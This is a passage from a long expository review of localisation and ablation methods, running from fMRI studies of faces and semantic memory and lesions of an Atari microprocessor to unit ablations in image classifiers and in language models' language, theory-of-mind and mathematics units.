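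### Faces and scenes in real brains

Cox and Rogers next applied the methods to fMRI scans that another group had collected. Ten people had looked at 30 pictures each of celebrities, famous places and objects, and Cox and Rogers used each method to look for the voxels that distinguish faces from places and objects. The contrast found less activity for faces around the parahippocampal cortex, which responds strongly to scenes. A separate test confined to the right fusiform face area, a region known for its strong response to faces, found more activity there. The searchlight and the L1 decoder both identified areas around the fusiform face area on both sides of the brain and nearby visual regions.

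The sparse-overlapping-sets LASSO instead selected a network that covered parts of all four lobes. To judge how unusual this was, Cox and Rogers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with the picture labels shuffled. With shuffled labels, the method never selected the same location in more than seven of the ten people, so they mapped only locations that it selected in at least eight. But its accuracy in predicting the category was 86.8%, not significantly different from ordinary LASSO's 88.6%, so accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer the wider map.

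A more informative test was to remove the established face and place areas from the decoder's input. If the widespread voxels had been a by-product of noise, the decoder should then have done badly, but it reached 87%, compared with 83% for a decoder that had only those areas. A decoder limited to the parietal and frontal lobes still reached 85.5%. Ordinary LASSO had selected no voxels in these two lobes when given the whole brain, but it reached 82.2% when limited to them, so its narrower map had left out voxels that carried usable information.

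The method sometimes selects voxels concentrated in particular areas rather than spread widely. When Cox and Rogers used it to distinguish places from faces and objects, it selected voxels concentrated around the known place areas and reached 79.3% accuracy.

Unlike in the simulation, the right voxels in the scans were not known in advance. The decoding results show that a classifier can read the face category from activity far outside the face areas, but not whether people need that activity to see a face. All the faces belonged to celebrities, so some of the frontal activity may reflect thoughts about their names and careers, or opinions of them. Participants rated how much they liked both the celebrities and the places, so the rating task cannot explain the whole difference between faces and places, but famous people and famous buildings probably prompt different thoughts.

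In *Searching through functional space reveals distributed visual, auditory, and semantic coding*, Kumar, Ellis and colleagues (2020) used searchlights that grouped voxels by how similarly they had responded to half of a television episode, rather than by their location in the brain. On the other half, the best of these searchlights decoded the meaning of scene descriptions about 94% better, relative to chance, than the best ordinary searchlights. The gains were only 5% for visual features and 8% for auditory features. Kumar and colleagues also tested both kinds of searchlight on simulated scans in which they had chosen where to put the signal. The advantage of grouping by response grew as they scattered the signal more widely, so the gain on real scans is at least consistent with scattered information.

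### Breaking a microprocessor one transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand at every level, the processor of an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed its circuits under a microscope and built a simulation that could run real games. Jonas and Kording chose three of these, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and disrupted each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn. They counted a game as broken if the chip never drew the game's first frame.

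| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

Of the transistors whose disruption broke at least one game, about 80% broke all three, and fewer than 10% broke only one. The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors on the chip.

A researcher who knew nothing about computers might call some of those 186 transistors "Donkey Kong transistors", a phrase Jonas and Kording use as an example of a bad inference. The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory and carries it out, and its transistors form general-purpose parts such as adders, which sum two numbers. No part of the chip is specific to one game. Suppose that, while starting up, Donkey Kong uses one type of instruction that the other two games do not. Of the three games, breaking a transistor needed for that instruction would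 stop only Donkey Kong, but it would also stop any other program that used the instruction.

The experimental result is therefore true of these three games, but the name wrongly implies that it holds for all programs. This is another case of false specificity, here produced by lesions, which many researchers trust more than measurements of activity. The test was also short, so a transistor that Space Invaders needs only after the first frame would count as unnecessary for it.

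The counts also depend on how Jonas and Kording broke the transistors. They forced each one permanently on instead of removing it. A transistor stuck on can send a false signal into the rest of the chip, so some of the 1,560 may cause harm when stuck on even though the chip doesn't need them. Forcing a transistor on would also have no effect if it was already on.

Comparing the three games would highlight the 186 transistors that affect only one game and cancel out the 1,560 that affect all three, which include most of what the chip needs to run any game. Someone who wanted to know how Donkey Kong runs would have to study those shared transistors first.

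Jonas and Kording also tested selectivity by plotting how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors switched on much more often at one brightness than at others, and their graphs resembled those of neurons in the visual system. None of the five examples shown has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that brightness and transistor activity both changed as the game moved through its stages. A localiser that compared bright pixels with dark ones would probably have selected these transistors anyway.

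Jonas and Kording found some of the chip's shared machinery by analyzing all the transistors together. They reduced the chip's activity to six underlying patterns. Two of these closely followed signals from the clock, which sets the pace for the whole processor, and another followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. They could make these matches only because they already knew which signals to look for, and they point out that the result gives little idea of how the chip computes anything.

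They think lesions would be more informative if the chip repeated a single operation, such as the same piece of arithmetic at every step. A video game uses too many functions at once, as do most behaviours that neuroscientists study. They also warn against generalising too readily from chips to brains. Disrupting a single transistor stopped at least one game in more than half of the cases, and there is little reason to expect such fragility in a brain, where redundancy is common.

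### Is there a hub for meaning in the brain?

Patients with semantic dementia provide a test. In this disease, the front part of the temporal lobe gradually wastes away on both sides of the brain, often more on the left, and people lose their knowledge of what words and objects mean. *Anterior temporal cortex and semantic memory* (Rogers, Hocking and colleagues, 2006) reports that patients have trouble naming pictures, matching sounds to pictures, drawing familiar things from memory and using everyday objects correctly. The loss typically affects every category of object, while other mental abilities remain fairly well preserved.

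Karalyn Patterson, Timothy Rogers and their colleagues concluded that the anterior temporal lobes act as a hub. On their account, other brain regions store what a thing looks like, sounds like and is called, and the hub connects this information, so that a person who sees a zebra can name it. Researchers have since proposed similar hubs in language models.

By contrast, most brain-scan studies of meaning in healthy people reported activity in the frontal lobe and further back in the temporal lobe, mainly on the left, and did not mention the anterior temporal lobes. Different categories also seemed to activate different regions. Some researchers concluded that no single region supports every kind of knowledge.

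#### Why scans might miss it

If the hub is equally active for animals and tools, subtracting the activity for one from the activity for the other cancels out the hub's contribution, as in the earlier calculations. This explains the results of studies that compared categories, but many studies instead compared a task about meaning with some other task, and their results depend on the choice of baseline.

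Suppose the region's activity is 10 while a person names either animals or tools, 8 while they rest in the scanner, and 2 while they press a button to match the word "left" or "right". Rest scores high because people with nothing to do tend to think about things, which uses knowledge. Subtracting the tool score from the animal score gives 0, subtracting the rest score gives 2, and subtracting the button-task score gives 8, so the region looks irrelevant, marginal or important depending on the comparison.

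Functional MRI may also miss the region because it picks up a poor signal from the anterior temporal lobes, especially in scanners with stronger magnets. A weak signal shrinks every measured difference between tasks, even when the tasks are well chosen. If signal loss were the only problem, a scanner without it should reveal the region whenever the comparison task requires little processing of meaning. If subtraction were also a problem, even that scanner would miss the region whenever both tasks used it equally.

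Rogers and colleagues dealt with both problems in one experiment. To avoid the signal loss, they used positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks blood flow with a radioactive tracer. For the contrast, they relied on the fact that patients with the disease lose specific knowledge first, forgetting that a zebra has stripes before they forget that it has four legs. Healthy people are usually quicker to classify a robin as a bird than as an animal, while patients do better with "animal". A task that requires a precise answer should therefore activate the hub more, even if it is no more difficult overall.

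Twelve healthy men saw a word and then a photograph, and decided whether the two matched. The word could be specific ("robin"), intermediate ("bird") or general ("animal"), with equivalent words for vehicles. The same 48 photographs appeared at every level, so differences between pictures could not explain the result. The researchers had used a pilot study to choose items for which people were equally fast and accurate at the specific and general levels. They looked at the brain areas where six patients with semantic dementia had lost the most tissue.

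Specific judgements produced more activity than general ones in the outer part of both anterior temporal lobes. Patients with damage in the same areas struggled most with specific knowledge. So the region does respond differently between tasks, provided the tasks place different demands on it. As with the Multiple Demand network, researchers can find it by varying the demand while keeping the subject matter the same.

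The experiment changed both the scanner and the contrast, so it doesn't show how much each had contributed to the earlier failures. Two older fMRI studies that Rogers and colleagues discuss give some indication. In one, people named pictures either precisely ("dog") or very generally ("living thing"). The precise names produced extra activity on the inner surface of the left anterior temporal lobe, so signal loss had not hidden the region completely. The other study compared "flamingo" with "bird" directly and found no difference there. An effect emerged only after the researchers subtracted activity from a second task about word meanings, and difficulty might explain it, because the specific judgements were also slower and less accurate. The choice of contrast clearly mattered, and signal loss probably made the effects of a poor choice worse.

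Later work has strengthened the case that the region serves many kinds of material. Rice, Lambon Ralph and Hoffman (2015), in *The Roles of Left Versus Right Anterior Temporal Lobes in Conceptual Knowledge*, combined 97 imaging studies. Activity in the anterior temporal lobes was mostly on both sides and overlapped heavily for all the types of stimulus they compared, with some small differences in emphasis. *Mapping the Multiple Graded Contributions of the Anterior Temporal Lobe Representational Hub* also cites recordings from inside the skull and magnetic stimulation of the region, neither of which depends on the fMRI signal. Proponents of the hub theory now describe the hub as "graded" rather than as the single uniform centre originally proposed.

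#### Knowledge without a hub

The main alternative to a hub is that knowledge consists of the sensory and motor traces themselves. Lambon Ralph (2014) describes this view in *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown*, although he favours a hub. On this view, the smell of an apple reactivates what a person knows about its look, taste and uses, and in the strongest version a hub adds nothing further. *Human white matter and knowledge representation* (2018) described a model of several specialised, connected regions as the dominant account of how the cortex represents meaning.

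Supporters of this view have to explain why damage to one part of the brain affects every category. One possible answer is that the damage is too widespread to identify a single hub. According to *The ventral and inferolateral aspects of the anterior temporal lobe are crucial*, semantic dementia affects much of the front half of the temporal lobe. An injury of that size could destroy several specialised areas, or the connections between them, and the patient would lose knowledge of all kinds even if no single area had served all of it. People with damage only to the inner part of this region do not have the same general loss, which narrows down where a hub could be. Even so, *White matter network underlying semantic processing* (2024) describes its exact location as controversial.

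*Why Are the Right and Left Hemisphere Conceptual Representations Different?* raises a related objection, that the patients' losses may not require an abstract store of knowledge independent of the senses. Snowden, Thompson and Neary (2011), in *Famous People Knowledge and the Right and Left Temporal Lobes*, tested patients whose damage was mainly on one side. They found no sign that the right side specialises in people and the left in general knowledge, but they did find clear effects of whether the material was visual, such as a famous face, or verbal, such as a famous name. A region could therefore matter for every category and still be divided by modality.

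The patients provide strong evidence that knowledge in general depends on some part of the anterior temporal lobes, enough to show that the earlier scans missed something important. They provide much weaker evidence that the region is a single hub or that the knowledge it holds is abstract.

### The 2006 dispute over functional localisers

In 2006, the same year as the PET study, *A critique of functional localisers* by Karl Friston and colleagues began an argument in the journal *NeuroImage* about whether researchers should use localisers at all. They criticised the common practice of running a short scan to find a region, such as the fusiform face area, and then reporting that region's average response in a separate main experiment. They argued that the separate scan is often unnecessary and can give a biased or overly narrow account of how the brain is organised.

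Friston and colleagues preferred a factorial design, which tests every combination of the conditions in one experiment. Suppose a region's response is 6 to faces and 2 to objects while people memorise pictures, but 3 to both while they only look. A localiser that uses the memory task would identify a "face region" with a difference of 4. Showing that the preference for faces depends on the task requires all four combinations, and a face localiser followed by a main experiment with a different task leaves some of them out.

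Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and conquer*, defended localisers by arguing that regions differ in position from person to person, as Fedorenko and colleagues later did for language. When researchers locate the fusiform face area from a group average, its preference for faces looks weaker than it is. Saxe and her co-authors added that testing a few regions chosen in advance, on new data, avoids the false positives that come from searching tens of thousands of voxels. Of 1,705 articles in one database that reported a significance level for a brain location, 49% gave only figures uncorrected for the number of tests.

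Friston and Henson (2006), in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, accepted that brains differ but denied that this required a separate localiser, since researchers can analyse each person individually in a whole-brain study. They also argued that a localiser increases statistical power by restricting the search to a smaller area, and that researchers can restrict the search in a whole-brain analysis in the same way.

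The critics were more persuasive about specificity. Measuring one region can show that it responds more strongly to faces, but not that other regions don't. Friston and Henson complained that people outside the field often think the fusiform face area is where the brain processes faces, although the standard contrast of faces with objects also picks out occipital and superior temporal regions. Saxe and colleagues agreed that one region is not enough and recommended studying several or adding a whole-brain analysis. Cox and Rogers's face results, 15 years later, strengthen the critics' concern, because the usual contrast had missed much of the information that a decoder could use.

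The two sides also disagreed about averaging. A region's average response describes it accurately only if all its parts respond alike, and Friston and Henson doubted that they do. Saxe and colleagues conceded that any region may contain a mixture of neurons with different functions, and treated this as something to test. They cited a study of the pattern of activity across voxels within the fusiform face area. The pattern distinguished faces from other things but not, for example, bottles from shoes.

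Saxe and colleagues' best defence was that finding a region with a localiser does not commit anyone to a theory of what it does. Researchers used one contrast to locate some frontal and parietal regions that later turned out to respond during a wide range of tasks, and they explicitly rejected the idea that these were specialised units. In another case, researchers found a region that responded more to scenes than to faces or objects, then showed people furnished rooms, empty rooms and the furniture alone. The region responded as strongly to empty rooms as to furnished ones, which suggested that it responds to the layout of a space and not to the number of things in it. In both cases, later tests changed or narrowed the interpretation.

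Friston and Henson predicted that regions defined by localisers would disappear from brain imaging within some years. They were wrong, and the method has since spread to language models, where the original reasons for it are weaker. Within one trained model, a unit stays in the same place for every input, so researchers don't need to find it again. Running extra conditions also takes little effort compared with scanning people. A researcher can measure every unit on every combination of category and task, which is close to the design Friston and Henson wanted.

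## Locating units and switching them off

A localiser may select units that the network doesn't need, so researchers usually ablate those units (switch them off) and measure how much performance drops. They first argued over the results of such tests in image classifiers, several years before anyone applied the localiser used to find the brain's language areas to a language model.

### Selective units in image classifiers

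Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether a network depends most on the units that respond most selectively to one class of image. They used a small network that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer network that sorts photographs into ten classes, and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The two larger networks are convolutional, which means that small filters slide across the image and each produces a grid of responses called a feature map. The researchers counted each feature map as one unit.

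For each unit, they took its average activity on the class that activated it most, μ₁, and its average on all the other classes, μ₂, and calculated

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

The result is 0 for a unit with the same average activation on every class and 1 for a unit active on only one. A unit equally active on k of K classes and inactive on the rest scores (K − k)/(K + k − 2). With ten classes, a unit that serves two scores 0.8 and one that serves nine scores 0.06. With 1,000 classes, a unit that serves a hundred scores 0.82, so a high score in the ImageNet network does not mean that a unit is dedicated to one class.

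Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero and measured the damage as the rise in the network's error on new images. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, almost no relationship. In the ten-class network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. They repeated the tests with mutual information, a measure that also counts some information about many classes, and got similar results. They warned that explaining a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

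However, they measured damage as an average over all the classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that a small average loss can include large losses on a few classes. They trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Averaged over 365 classes, these two losses come to about a tenth of a point. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half of the units in the bed unit's layer each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed.

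With 365 classes, the damage to the worst-affected class will look large partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions. They rotated the layer's coordinates at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotated everything back. This did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a real unit. Individual units in these layers therefore carry class information that arbitrary directions do not. This fits the earlier point that applying a nonlinear function to each unit separately makes single units more meaningful.

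The more selective a unit was, the more removing it hurt the worst-affected class. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the selectivity scores, and it correctly predicted the worst-affected class for 38% of units in two networks not used in training. Uniform random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. The classifier was still wrong for most units, perhaps because a unit can be selective for an object, such as a bed, that appears in several kinds of place.

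The two sets of findings are compatible. Average accuracy mainly reveals units that many classes depend on, whereas accuracy on each class also reveals units that only a few depend on. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports both kinds in one network, and some units that were not important at all. A localiser that compared bedrooms with other places would probably find the bed unit, but it could miss a unit that every class depends on.

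### Training a network to avoid selective units

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit it learned to use, but not whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested this by adding the term −α × (average selectivity) to the training loss. A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. They exempted the final layer because its units have to be selective for the network to name a class.

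A mild penalty on selectivity improved one network, ResNet18, on a reduced version of ImageNet. Average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22, and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty cut selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. In a second network, trained on ten classes, cutting selectivity to about a twentieth of its usual level lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity made the networks worse even at the weakest setting tested. At the strongest, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

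A network under such a penalty could have kept its selectivity by moving it from individual units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so this shift does not explain the whole result. However, the maximum stayed above the selectivity of the single units, and it barely changed in the last two convolutional layers. Near the output, these networks still had strongly class-selective combinations of units, so a search through single units would underestimate their selectivity.

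The experiment shows that a network can classify images well with hardly any selective units, so a network may have the ability even if a localiser finds none. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, which do develop selective units and may use them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later found that selectivity matters for learning in the first rounds of training. According to the same paper, Leavitt and Morcos found in follow-up work that more selective networks are more robust to deliberate attacks but less robust to natural disturbances to an image.

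### Ablating the language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues extended the question to language models. In each of ten models, they ranked the units with their language localiser and ablated the top 0.125%, 0.25%, 0.5% and 1%. In a model with 131,072 units, the smallest set has 164 units. For comparison, they drew random units from the rest of the model and averaged the results of three draws.

They measured the damage on two collections of grammar tests, SyntaxGym and BLiMP, and on GLUE, a set of tasks that test sentence comprehension. Removing 0.125% of the units lowered performance by a Cohen's d of 0.8 for the language units and 0.1 for the random ones. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and by convention 0.8 is a large effect. With 1% of the units gone, the models could hardly produce text. Asked to continue "The quick brown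 fox", Mistral-7B repeated "fool" over and over after losing its language units, but completed the sentence normally after losing random ones.

On GLUE, the models lost much more of their ability to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English, or whether a film review is positive, than of their ability to judge whether a passage answers a question. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the less affected tasks may rely partly on other units.

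The random ablations make it unlikely that removing any 1% of a model would do the same harm, but they do not show that the located units serve only language. The researchers note that the comparison with brain damage fails here. A tester can give a patient an arithmetic problem without words, but a language model that has lost its language units can no longer understand the question, so it fails every task posed in words. A low score on a reasoning test would therefore not show whether those units also take part in reasoning.

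### Mixed results for reasoning and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated the experiment with their localiser based on sums and their localiser for theory of mind, the ability to reason about minds. They used ten models trained to follow instructions and removed the top 1% of units each time.

If the first set of units serves effortful reasoning in general, removing it should hurt performance most on difficult problems. The researchers tested this on 4,914 multiple-choice mathematics questions at five levels of difficulty. The expected pattern was clear in three models, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, Gemma-1.1-7B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, and weaker in the others.

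For theory of mind, they used ToMi, a set of 620 short stories in which somebody moves an object while another character is either present or absent. An absent character has a false belief about where the object is, so units that serve reasoning about beliefs should matter more for questions about these stories. Four of the ten models showed such specialisation, including Mistral-7B-Instruct. Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct did not, although it had shown the expected pattern for mathematics.

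Three or four successes in ten models are hard to interpret. Some models may organise these abilities more separately than others, but a few of the ten could also show the expected pattern by chance. Selecting those few by their results and then testing them as a group makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers also used only one test for each ability and one size of ablation.

### A larger test with better controls

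Two of the same researchers then worked on a larger study of theory of mind and mathematics, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025). It used 11 language models and five vision-language models, which also accept images. The models had between 3 billion and 90 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The localisers again compared false-belief stories with outdated-photograph stories, and hard sums with easy ones.

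They removed the top 1% of units, the bottom 1%, or a random 1%, and repeated the random removal 15 times for each model. They then tested the language models on three sets of questions about stories and one set of mathematics questions, and the vision-language models on two sets that include images.

Removing the top units did not cause significantly more damage than the control ablations. On the MATH questions, removing the bottom units did significantly more damage than removing either the top units or random ones. Another unexpected result was that removing the units found with arithmetic lowered accuracy on all three sets of story questions more than removing the units found with stories about false beliefs.

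These results weaken the case that the two localisers find units specialised for reasoning about minds or for mathematics. They do not overturn the finding about language, because Jamaa and colleagues did not retest the language localiser. The tests also used only 11 models, and only five for the image questions, so they could have missed a modest difference. The failure has several possible explanations, which have different implications for the method.

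#### The tasks may share units

To work out where Anna will look for her keys, a model has to keep track of the keys, the drawer and who was in the room, much as it has to keep track of intermediate information in a long sum. If the same units do this in both tasks, comparing hard sums with easy ones could find them, because hard sums use them more. The theory-of-mind contrast would tend to miss them, because a story about an outdated photograph also requires the model to keep track of what changed. The units found with sums could then matter more for the story questions than the units found with stories. On this explanation, both localisers work as the formula predicts, but the names given to the units are wrong.

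#### The sets of inputs may be too small

With ten stories on each side, a unit whose average activation differs by one standard deviation between the sides has an expected t of only about 2.2. But 1% of units with no real difference would reach a t of about 2.6 by chance. A rule that selects the top 1% of units would therefore miss most units with a real difference of this size and select largely noise units instead. Switching off noise units should do about as much damage as switching off random ones, which is roughly what Jamaa and colleagues observed for theory of mind.

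The mathematics localiser in the earlier study had 100 sums on each side, which would raise the same unit's t to about 7.1. If the new study used similar numbers, its arithmetic units were selected more reliably. This could explain part of the cross-task result without any special connection between sums and beliefs. Jamaa and colleagues recommend more varied inputs, including multiplication, logic puzzles and memory tasks. They also suggest keeping only the units that two different social localisers both select.

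#### The units may be the wrong ones to measure

Both studies measured the coordinates of each block's output, and any one coordinate may capture little of a concept. If a model's reasoning about beliefs is spread over many coordinates, removing the top 1% would leave most of it in place. A null result would then reflect the choice of unit and would be weak evidence about whether the ability has its own mechanism. Jamaa and colleagues suggest also looking at activity inside the blocks.

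#### The scoring rule changed

AlKhamissi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model gave it a higher probability than the alternatives, whereas Jamaa and colleagues had the model write its answer. A damaged model may still give the right option the highest probability but no longer produce a usable reply. With two options, a model that picks at random scores about 50% under the probability rule, but a model that writes gibberish can score 0% on written answers. Any general damage from an ablation therefore lowers the written score more, and can hide a smaller effect that is specific to the task.

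Jamaa and colleagues changed the scoring, the models and the tests together, so their results cannot separate these explanations. Scoring the same damaged models both ways would at least show how much the scoring rule contributed.

### Outlier units and the choice of ablation

Jamaa and colleagues did not challenge the language result, but Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) argue in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that the localiser may have found outlier units. These are units in a transformer whose activity is up to 20 times larger than their neighbours' on almost any input. Merely storing their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. If the top 1% contained such units, setting them to zero would badly damage the model's language even if they had no particular connection with language.

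Suppose a block outputs 4,096 numbers, including one outlier with a size of 20, and the rest have a size of about 1. The outlier accounts for about 9% of the output's squared length, while 41 ordinary units, or 1% of the total, account for about 0.9%. A random 1% of units has a 1% chance of including any particular outlier. Three such draws could easily miss all the important outliers, so random ablations would look harmless.

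Large activity alone would not make AlKhamissi and colleagues' method select an outlier unit, because they used a t-score. Multiplying a unit's activity by 20 multiplies both the difference between its two averages and the standard deviation by 20, so t stays the same. Hanna and colleagues argue that a method based on differences in activity will tend to select outliers because their activity is so large, but this is true of the raw difference, not of t. An outlier would reach the top 1% only if its activity differed reliably between sentences and non-words. That could still happen, since a steady unit can have a high t-score even if the difference is small.

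#### Zero, mean or a value from another input

Hanna and colleagues also object to setting units to zero. Most units in a language model are rarely at zero, so the ablation can feed later blocks a pattern of activity unlike any that occurred in training. When performance falls, a researcher cannot tell whether the model needed the unit's information or the unfamiliar pattern disrupted the later blocks.

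If a unit stays near 5.0 on every input, as in the earlier example, zero ablation changes it by about 5 and may greatly harm the model's performance. Mean ablation leaves the unit at about 5.0 and does almost no harm. Mean ablation tests whether the model uses how a unit varies between inputs, and zero ablation also tests whether the model relies on the unit's usual level.

Mean ablation, which sets units to their mean, did significantly more damage than setting them to zero when Morcos and colleagues compared the two in their ten-class image networks. This is probably because these units pass through ReLU, which makes zero a common value. Suppose a unit is at 0 on nine images out of ten and at 10 on the other. Setting it to its mean of 1, a value it never takes, adds a small false signal on the nine images where it would have been 0.

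Setting units to their average values can also create combinations that never occur naturally. For example, if one of two units is always at 1 while the other is at 0, the network never produces a state with both at 0.5. Hanna and colleagues prefer activation patching, which uses values the network produces on another input, although combining these with activity from the original input can still create an unfamiliar state.

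#### Controls that would settle the matter

The simplest check is to leave any outliers out of the language units and repeat the ablation. If the damage remains, outliers cannot explain it. A stricter control would match each language unit with another unit from the same block that has a similar average size but a t-score near zero. Mean ablation or patching would test whether the damage comes from losing information or from setting the units to an unfamiliar value.

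Researchers could also test whether the damage is confined to language by using tasks that involve no language. Hanna and colleagues used two such tasks for another purpose. In one, the model completes sums written only in symbols, such as "25 + 3 =". In the other, it repeats the last of four random tokens. If removing the language units hurt performance on these tasks as much as it hurt performance on grammar, the name "language network" would be hard to defend.

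Jamaa and colleagues set units to zero instead of using mean ablation, and they did not match their random and bottom units for size. The bottom 1% of units may not be a neutral control. The paper describes them as the units with the lowest activity during the task. If a large negative value counts as low, they would include a unit that stays near −20, and such outliers might explain why switching off the bottom units did so much damage on the mathematics questions. If the ranking instead used the sign of the t-score, the bottom units would be those with strongly negative scores, which can be as informative as the top ones.

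### Theory of mind and the use of language in context

*On Emergent Social World Models*, by Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), deals with the shortage of inputs. It mainly examines whether language models use the same machinery for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which covers irony, hints and other cases where a speaker's meaning differs from the literal words. Understanding a sarcastic remark seems to require some idea of what the speaker thinks. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. This could be because models that are better in general tend to be better at both, so the researchers also ablated units in 20 of the models.

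#### The localisers and the control units

The four groups of localiser stories cover false beliefs and desires, communication, moral responsibility, and economic games. They are modelled on materials that had worked in brain scans. GPT-5 wrote 100 new stories for each condition, 1,400 in all. In the game stories, the target and control versions are identical until the final question. For example, a player offers to share 20 euros equally, but a computer glitch shows the offer as 1 euro, and the second player rejects it. One version asks what the second player believes, and the other asks how much money he now has. This matching removes differences in wording that could affect the contrast in less closely matched stories.

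Tsvilodub and colleagues made eight localisers from these four groups. Five pool all the target stories and compare them with all the control stories. The other three are stricter and score each unit by its weakest result across all pairings of a target set with a control set. If more than 1% of a model's units passed the significance test, the researchers kept the 1% with the largest absolute scores. In repeated tests on stories left out of the selection, the units found by most localisers again distinguished target from control stories, though the stricter localisers were less consistent.

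The control ablation removed the same number of units, those with t-scores closest to zero. These can include hubs or outliers that are equally active on both sets of stories, so the control may itself do considerable harm, which makes it a demanding comparison in that respect. However, the control units are not matched for size, so the comparison does not resolve the outlier objection.

#### The effects

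The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. They fitted one statistical model to the results from all 20 language models and all eight localisers. A larger estimate in the table means a larger loss of accuracy, on the statistical model's scale.

| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind tasks: located units removed, against intact model | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
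| Theory-of-mind tasks: located units removed, against control units removed | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Pragmatic tasks: located units removed, against intact model | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Pragmatic tasks: located units removed, against control units removed | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| General language tests: located units removed, against intact model | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| Extra loss on pragmatic tasks compared with general language tests | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

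The located units mattered more than the control units for both abilities, but the difference is small. Removing the control units did about three-quarters as much damage to theory of mind as removing the located ones (0.19 compared with 0.25), and the proportion for pragmatics is about the same. If the estimates are in log-odds, the usual scale for this kind of model, a loss of 0.25 would lower a model's accuracy from 70% to about 64.5%, while a loss of 0.06, the difference between the two, would lower it only to about 69%. Jamaa and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of this size with 11 models.

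The evidence that the units are specific to social reasoning is even weaker. Accuracy on general language tests did not clearly fall, but the interval includes losses larger than the one estimated for theory of mind. The loss on pragmatic tasks was also not clearly greater than the loss on general language.

The results also depended on the localiser. The localisers based on false beliefs and desires and on economic games both showed the advantage over the control units, but removing the units found with the game stories also damaged general language. The stricter version of the false-belief and desire localiser showed the advantage marginally. The localiser based on communication, which seems the closest match to pragmatics, did not show the predicted advantage, and the researchers describe this as puzzling.

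In a further test, removing the located units hurt entity tracking, which means following which object is in which box and doesn't involve anyone's beliefs, about as much as it hurt the social tasks. Theory of mind and pragmatics plausibly share some units in these models, but those units may track people and things in a story without representing anyone's mind. This also makes shared units a more credible explanation for the cross-task result of Jamaa and colleagues.

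Tsvilodub and colleagues set the units to zero and list this as a limitation. They address one objection to the earlier work by using larger sets of stories, and they use more careful statistics. But neither they nor Jamaa and colleagues tested the outlier explanation.

### When an ablation does too little damage

Zero ablation can exaggerate a unit's importance, but ablation can also hide it. The simplest reason is redundancy, as in the earlier example of two components that each supply "Paris". Leavitt and Morcos warn that a researcher who removes only one copy could wrongly conclude that the information is unimportant. They cite Amjad and colleagues, who found that selectivity had little benefit when they removed single units, but some benefit when they removed many together.

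Training with dropout can create this redundancy. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network learns to work without any particular one. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can do this by copying the same information into several units. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the fifth layer of AlexNet, removing any single unit there did much less damage to the worst-affected class. Overall accuracy was only about two percentage points lower than without dropout, so the network kept most of its ability to recognise places even though almost every unit in the layer looked less important.

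Removing units in groups can reveal effects that removing them singly misses. In the ordinary version of AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing random units had almost no effect. A large effect was to be expected because the researchers chose the units that did the most damage, but the result does show that a class can depend on a small group. A localiser that removes 1% of a model at once also catches many duplicates, though it misses any that fall just below the cut-off.

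#### Self-repair

A network can also compensate for a removed part in a way that no recording of its normal activity would reveal. Suppose one attention head usually supplies the name "Paris", and a later head supplies it only if it is missing from the residual stream. When a researcher removes the first head, the second becomes active and the answer hardly changes. This is called self-repair, or the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads to replace severed ones.

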